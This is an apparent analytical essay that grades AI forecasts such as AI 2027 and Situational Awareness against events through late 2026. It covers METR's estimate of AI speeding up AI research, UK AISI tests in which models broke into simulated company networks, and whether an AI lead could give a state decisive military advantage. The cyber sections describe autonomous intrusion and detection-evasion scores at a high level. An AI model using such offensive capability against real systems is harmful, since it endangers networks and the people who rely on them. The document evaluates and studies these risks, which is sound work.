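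The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts, and some of its choices made a big difference to the results. It averaged by category because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have raised the average to 75 percent. The team also had two versions of its forecast for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It reported that progress was at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of its model and 66 percent of the pace in its originally published graph, which contained an error.

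*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review of the scenario, found that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, about a month behind schedule. That is fairly close to the 65 percent figure, because six months after publication, a 65 percent pace would put events only about two months behind.

The newsletter Second Thoughts was more critical. It argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up its own development, and that the team had graded progress on that measure at only 17 percent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, so the trend was about as steep as they had expected but had started lower. The newsletter's writer accepted this and corrected the post. The team had still made an error, because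 in early 2025 it overestimated how much AI was helping researchers.

A different objection, from a reader of Second Thoughts, is that AI 2027 tells two stories. AI improves fairly steadily until early 2027, then suddenly takes over most office work. Even if the first story proves accurate, that is weak evidence for the second.

Events could also move more slowly than the scenario without falling behind the team's forecast. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that reality would be slower about four times in five. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has a longer record. It predicted that the US would limit chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

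By August 2026, AI progress had caught up somewhat with the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated its pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. They also found that the scenario was clearly wrong on a geopolitical forecast. It had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and they saw no sign of that.

### How the team's dates moved

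Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later, then earlier. The table uses the team's own milestones. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Coding automation means a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
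| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| December 2025 | Coding automation | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Coding automation | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Coding automation | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In January, several newspapers presented the later dates as a retreat from a confident forecast of 2027. The AI Futures Project objected that 2027 had been its most likely single year, and that the newspapers had compared it with its new median dates. The team had pushed its dates back by about three to four years in nine months, but from a later starting point than the newspapers implied.

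The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April reversal. AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than the team expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length AI must handle to automate coding, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

In August the team put more weight on how much AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of this method is easy to check. Kokotajlo assumed that programmers currently worked at 2 times their unaided speed, that the gain above 1 doubled every 5 months, and that full automation would correspond to 20 times. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. (The team's full model, which adds feedback from AI research, gives earlier dates.)

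The forecast date for full automation depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which is hard to measure. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 4 times, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. METR's experiments had found 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would put full automation in 2030. Lifland's 80 percent range in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which seems about right for a forecast that depends on such an uncertain number.

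A forecaster who uses evidence well may revise often, but should be about as likely to move a median later as earlier, since any predictable revision could have been made sooner. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Lifland attributed the late starting date to a rule of thumb that people who work on AI and AI safety are biased toward early dates. The resulting discount was much too large, and defense analysts have similar reasons to discount what AI company leaders predict.

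### The acceleration that even the boldest forecasters missed

Between August and October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best outside evidence so far on the part of AI 2027 that had looked weakest in February. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the work (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They reviewed unpublished test results, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

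Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of AI 2027 on that measure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. If the 1.7 is right, the most aggressive forecasters in the debate were far too cautious about something less than three months away, and a forecast of 4 percent scores 0.92, close to the superforecasters' score on the math olympiad.

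The speed-up of 1.7 is for overall AI progress, while the 1.9 that AI 2027 depicted for the end of 2026 was for software research alone. Overall progress also comes from bigger training runs, which AI has not yet sped up much, so software research has to speed up by more than 1.7 to raise the total that far. Suppose, for illustration, that software and computing power normally contribute half each. Software research would then have to go 2.4 times as fast, because half of 1 plus half of 2.4 is 1.7.

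Researchers' own work would have to speed up even more. Software research needs experiments as well as people, and experiments need computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a standard economic model in which the two matter equally, so that doubling the output of research takes four times the labor. By that rule, 2.4 times the software progress takes about 5.8 times the labor. Cotra's own estimate, which starts from a doubling of overall progress and allows for discoveries getting harder to make, is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. (Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.)

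The 1.7 estimate is best treated as provisional. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers.

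The November update's forecasters all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AGI, in their demanding sense, will arrive before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. Anyone will be able to score these forecasts soon. If AGI arrives in time, the forecaster at 35 percent will score 0.42 and the one at 65 percent 0.12. If it doesn't, the scores will be reversed.

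The update uses several methods, and most of them point to 2027. But many of the methods use METR's estimate or other figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned that their modeling might contain errors.

### Situational Awareness after two years

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays contain fewer numbers than AI 2027 but make several testable claims. The central one is that computing power and better algorithms would each contribute about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year, or a factor of ten together. Nathan Delisle audited this claim in June 2025 and found the pace roughly supported, though individual models fell up to half an order of magnitude, or about six months of progress, above or below the trend.

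Spending on chips and datacenters has run ahead of Aschenbrenner's projections, which is his clearest success, but revenue has fallen short. He sketched annualized AI revenue of about $100 billion, while the most generous figure that Jamie Harris could find in a March 2026 evaluation was about $60 billion. Revenue had still already passed what AI 2027 predicted for that spring. Harris also noted that models had reached the expected test scores, but the improvement hadn't felt like the shocking leap in quality that Aschenbrenner described.

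Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake was about open models, which anyone can download and run. He expected them to fade as the leading US companies kept their best algorithms secret. In mid-2026 the Chinese open models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were roughly three to six months behind the best closed models and far cheaper. Amodei estimated in November that Chinese models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, and the prediction would still be wrong with a gap of that size. Someone could defend a narrower version, since the best models are still closed. But Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the labs to keep the technology from rivals, and that achieves much less if those rivals can build something similar within a year.

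His prediction of AGI by 2027, meaning models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, is still open, with about 13 months left. In mid-2026 no AI had shown that it could carry out a whole research program by itself, but METR's findings have since made the prediction look considerably better. He called it "strikingly plausible" without giving a probability, so nobody will be able to say how good a forecast it was. The date he gave for a decisive military advantage, the early 2030s, is too far off to grade.

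### AI-written code and the million programmers

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) tested a charitable reading of the prediction, limited to code at Anthropic, and concluded that even this had not come true by the deadline.

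Amodei's forecast came close to true later. Before February 2025, AI had written only a few percent of Anthropic's code. By June 2026, the company's model Claude was writing 80 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90 percent when scripts and experimental code are included (The Decoder, 2026). So the forecast was several months too early even for his own company, but anyone who dismissed it as salesmanship and expected little change was much further off.

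Amodei's company, Anthropic, also predicted in 2025 that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, a forecast that can soon be checked. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but thought this one was unlikely to come true and wished Anthropic had also made predictions for the years before then.

Defense research organizations have made far fewer forecasts that can be scored. Geist and Lohn suggested that AI might play parts of wargames at superhuman levels by 2040, but they gave no probability. CIGI gave a timeframe, the "coming five years," but only for something it called possible. The best source from the security world is probably the IST survey, whose respondents gave probabilities for specific dates, but its median date for AGI, 2032, can't be checked for years.

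The nearest thing to a test is a hypothetical in Mitre's March 2025 testimony, in which an AI lab announces "in the next few years" that it can supply the equivalent of a million top programmers. AI's share of new code is a poor measure of how close the labs are, because it doesn't show how much more work gets done. Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents, but the company called that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the best model quadrupled their output, and Anthropic thought the real gain was smaller. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that eight times the code implies that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' total output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

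None of this is equivalent to a million programmers. If a lab had 5,000 technical employees (an invented figure) and each really did the work of 12 people, the gain would equal 55,000 extra staff. This comparison slightly understates AI's contribution, because one person working 12 times as fast is more useful on a hard problem than 12 people who have to coordinate. But the labs still employ programmers, and Mitre's lab could presumably do without them.

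Mitre's timing may still turn out well, although the scenario was a hypothetical without odds and so can't be scored as a forecast. Most people in Wark's survey took "next few years" to mean two to five years, which for this testimony would be March 2027 to March 2030. The August medians for full coding automation all fall in that window (November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland), and the forecasters have become more bullish since. More than two and a half years before the earliest of those dates, Mitre had picked a scenario worth preparing for.

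## Has an AI lead yet produced decisive military advantage?

By early December 2026, no state had visibly turned a lead in AI into the power to impose its will on a strong rival. Governments hide their best capabilities, so public evidence can't rule out a smaller or secret advantage. AI has come closest to the predictions in hacking, where it took about seven months to go from beating a weakly defended practice network to beating a hardened one.

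Hacking is also a fair test of RAND's language, because Mitre's example of a wonder weapon in his testimony was a cyberattack that leaves its victim unable to strike back in cyberspace. The attacker would have to break into well-defended networks, do it in many places at about the same time without raising the alarm, and disable everything that could retaliate. AI has now shown considerable skill at breaking in, but public tests provide much less evidence about whether it can meet the other requirements.

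### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine.

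The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and that no earlier model had completed it. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

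Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts by mid-May. It also became the first model to finish AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about 15 hacking tests and puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Most of the clear improvement was in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw once someone has found it.

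The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organizations rose to 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. However, Anthropic had offered defenders up to $100 million of free use of the model, so some of the rise presumably came from defenders searching harder. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and gave its maintainers four false alarms.

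Anthropic's lead over other US companies was short. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4 percent on AISI's hardest individual hacking tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI thinks some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos and several tests had become too easy to distinguish the two models. The gap on Epoch's own index was about four months of normal progress.

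In June, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview proved "beyond doubt" that AI models were now tools of strategic consequence. This claim is reasonable but much weaker than a claim of dominance, since oil prices and submarine cables also have strategic consequences. In its April announcement, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", which is a recommendation and doesn't imply that Mythos gave them such a lead.

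### The hardened network

AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build a harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. Unlike earlier networks, it had no weak route that AISI had planted for the models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run.

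Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login, and had to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research systems. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that they did it by forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier networks.

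| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to last much longer. So AISI, which in April had been the most careful institution about what Mythos Preview could do, was too conservative about what would come next.

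The conditions favored the models in several ways:

- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.
- The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.
- An important Windows defense, Credential Guard, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network.

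Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares the last of these to starting with a foothold that an attacker would normally have to gain. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI, however, calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks that bigger budgets or a human partner could improve them.

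A perfect record over 12 runs is impressive but doesn't demonstrate near-perfect reliability. A model with a 78 percent success rate would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12. Showing a 99 percent success rate with the same confidence would take about 300 successes in a row. A state could run that many tests on a replica of a rival's network for about $50,000, at $168 each. But the replica would contain only what the attacker already knew about the rival, so it would leave out unknown backup systems, which are the most likely to spoil a disarming strike.

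Money would hardly limit a larger attack, since 10,000 attempts on networks like Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million. The need to avoid detection might limit it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that the model averaged 100 percent on simulated network attacks but only 52 percent on evading detection, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores don't measure the odds of getting caught in a real attack, but they suggest that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking into networks and hardly better at evading detection, which a surprise strike depends on.

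Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI described Zero Energy as hardened, but the same model broke into it in every run it finished. The two evaluators probably define "hardened" differently, and the missing Windows defense and the router mistake make Zero Energy easier to break into than its design intended.

AISI believes its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the company's highest level. OpenAI lists two ways a model can reach that level, neither of which requires it to defeat a country that is fighting back. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy result bears mainly on the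 second.

### Patches, warnings and attacks

Anthropic gave early access to 11 large companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. In October it opened a wider program with three levels of access for security professionals. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky hacking help than the version AISI had tested, and reserved a more permissive version for approved users.

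Software makers fixed flaws at a record rate. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel alone patched more than a thousand in one month. Anyone can install those patches, including the governments of China and Russia. The companies with the best hacking models therefore used part of their lead to fix flaws that the United States might otherwise have exploited against its rivals.

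Governments mostly issued warnings and advice. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI would transform cyber operations in months rather than years. China's top intelligence official voiced similar concerns, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Three US agencies published ten practices for "super intelligence incident readiness", according to Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their risks and expose less of their equipment to the internet.

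For months, experts saw patches increase without a matching increase in attacks. Then on November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers who combine hacking software meant for security testing with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. AI let them work faster and at larger scale, and they often didn't need the best model.

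Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. He began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical. A defender also has to persuade an organization to interrupt its work and replace old equipment, which a better AI model does little to speed up. RAND researchers were more hopeful about defense in a 2026 study, but they were looking further ahead.

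British officials have forecast AI's effect on cyber threats with dates and odds. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it "highly likely", which means 80 to 90 percent on the official British scale, that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient, and unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. Security institutions can evidently make more definite forecasts when they have incidents and test results to work from.

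US companies had the strongest known hacking models throughout the year, so the United States probably had an edge in cyber operations and may have used it secretly. But there is little public evidence that the edge would last. A second US company came close to Anthropic's model within weeks, and by the autumn criminals were using weaker but capable models that anyone can download. AISI hasn't yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so we don't know how far ahead OpenAI was in December.

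### An attack on a signature scheme

In July, Mythos Preview produced a result closer to the discoveries that believers in wonder weapons have in mind. Anthropic reported that the model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method for the digital signatures that computers use to check who sent a message or a software update. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and experts had examined it for two years. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

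The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys in bits. If a forger needed 2¹²⁸ steps before, they would now need 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com.

Nobody gained access to anything, because no one had put HAWK into use. If a government had privately found a similar weakness in a signature method that a rival's armed forces relied on, it might have forged orders or software updates for years, perhaps without the rival ever knowing. That would have been a large advantage in intelligence and sabotage, but it wouldn't have disarmed a submarine at sea carrying sealed orders.

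HAWK's designers could abandon it in a day because no system depended on it, but replacing a method already built into satellites, radios and weapons can take many years. The result is decent evidence for Amodei's general point that AI can find things experts have missed. It is weaker evidence about military effect, which depends on what the rival uses, whether the rival has a backup, and who finds the weakness first.

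### How long the leads are

The AI Futures Project estimated that the top US companies were zero to two months apart in early 2026. A reader of its post replied that no company was really in the lead any more, since each was ahead in different areas. China's best models are roughly 3 to 12 months behind, depending on the estimate, so nobody has the two- or three-year lead that Aschenbrenner and Amodei assume in their boldest claims.

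The main reply is that automated AI research could widen the present leads, and there is something to this, though "widen" has two meanings.

Suppose two countries follow the same path in AI, and the second is nine months behind. When AI begins to speed up the leader's research, the leader pulls away. Nine months later the follower reaches the same point and gets the same speed-up. It is still nine months behind on the calendar, but those nine months now represent more progress. The table shows how much ordinary progress a lead would be worth at different speeds.

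| Lead on the calendar | At 1.7 times normal speed | At 4 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.4 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | 10 months | 2 years | 5 years |
| 12 months | 20 months | 4 years | 10 years |

Lifland and colleagues calculated the 1.7 speed-up from METR's study of Anthropic. If it applied to all the leading US companies, a lead of 6 to 12 months over China would equal 10 to 20 months of ordinary progress, which overlaps with the low end of Aschenbrenner's range of one to three years. AI progress would have to run at three times the normal speed for a 12-month lead to equal the three years in Amodei's comparison, and at six times for a 6-month lead. Neither speed seems far-fetched if AI takes over most AI research.

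The weak point is the time it takes to build weapons. Pimpale expects a disarming strike to need two to five years of building, and a follower nine months behind would have the leader's present AI well before the leader could finish. The leader would need a weapon it could build in a few months, or one made almost entirely of software. This is a good reason to watch cyber operations more closely than missile defense.

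The two countries may not follow the same path, either. Amodei considers limits on chip exports a major contributor to the US lead, and the stricter limits he wants could also put China further behind in time. A deliberate slowdown by US companies, or theft from them, would shorten the lead.

How fast AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence also matters. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that step was about one year and Lifland's about two. If the step takes a year and the leader is a year ahead, it would have superintelligence when its rival had only just automated coding. With a two-month lead, the rival would be close behind throughout. The one-year difference between the forecasts therefore matters a great deal to whether anyone would ever have a monopoly, and there is no precedent to settle which is right.

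### Targeting in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, with far better AI than their opponent. Newsweek reported that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to The Next Web, the system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

This is evidence that AI can speed up a military staff's work, but a count of strikes doesn't show how many targets were correctly identified. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know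 what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The share of Iran's mobile missile launchers that the attackers found and destroyed would be the most useful number for the argument about nuclear deterrence. It would have to come from an independent count after the war. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but the US Air Force's own postwar survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Many pilots had apparently mistaken decoys and ordinary trucks for launchers. Sensors and software are much better now, but an attacker's wartime figures still deserve the same suspicion. A good study would also have to estimate how much of the improvement came from AI rather than from drones and control of the air.

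Destroying even a very high share of Iran's launchers would be weak evidence that an attacker could disarm a nuclear power. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so a launcher that escaped could fire only conventional missiles, which an attacker can survive. Destroying 90 percent of the launchers would have been a success there, but not against Russia or China, whose remaining launchers could fire nuclear missiles. Those countries also have nuclear submarines and much stronger air defenses, and an attacker could not spend days or weeks hunting for the launchers it had missed.

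A poor result would be weak evidence in the other direction, because the AI of early 2026 was far from superintelligence and the militaries that used it had added it to their existing practices without changing them much. The war therefore provides some evidence about how well armed forces absorb AI, the step that Richard Danzig and RAND emphasize, but very little about the forecast of dominance.

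### Earlier predictions of decisive advantage

People have expected a new technology to overturn the military balance before. Four predictions from the nuclear age make a small comparison class.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. In July 1949, US intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets, who had obtained the American design through spies, tested one the next month. The United States had overestimated its lead by about four years. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviets from blockading West Berlin in 1948, when the United States had about 50 bombs. The bombs may have helped deter them from shooting down the planes that supplied the city, so the advantage was probably worth something, but it was far from decisive.

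In 1983, President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Over the next decade, the program spent about $30 billion without deploying a defense against a large Soviet attack. In 1987, a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least another ten years of research to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could provide one. Soviet leaders still took the program seriously, and it became the main obstacle to a sweeping disarmament deal at the Reykjavik summit in 1986.

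Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy Russia's or China's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike. They modeled a surprise attack on Russia, whose submarines rarely went to sea and whose warning radars had gaps, and found that it had a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces. Nobody tested this, so they may have been right about what was possible that year. But no US government behaved as if it could impose its will on Russia. Any opening the United States had didn't last, as both rivals then modernized their forces and China went from a few hundred warheads to more than 600.

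The fourth prediction isn't due yet. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged that the oceans were at least likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s, leaving submarines unable to hide. They expected this even without superintelligence, and doubted that better ways of hiding would keep up with detection. They attached explicit probabilities to these judgments, which makes their study easier to score than almost anything that RAND or the AI companies have published on the subject.

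None of the three older cases produced dominance over a rival that had nuclear weapons or would soon have them. This should lower the starting estimate, but not by much. If predictions like these came true a third of the time, three in a row would still fail about 30 percent of the time. The cases are also unrepresentative, since people remember the grand predictions that failed. A list of quieter advantages would include the US Navy's success at tracking Soviet submarines.

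People who expect dominance can answer that none of these cases involved automated research. That is a strong answer for the Strategic Defense Initiative, which failed mostly because the science was immature and the hardware cost too much. Faster research might fix both problems. At Aschenbrenner's tenfold pace, the progress in sensors that Bradbury and colleagues expected by the mid-2050s would take about three years.

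Automated research is a weaker answer to the other two cases. The atomic monopoly ended because a determined rival stole the design and built its own bomb, and whatever advantage Lieber and Press had found disappeared because rivals saw it and spent money to counter it. Automated research would give such rivals less time to react. It would also make a stolen model far more valuable than a stolen bomb design, because the thief could use it for research the same day.
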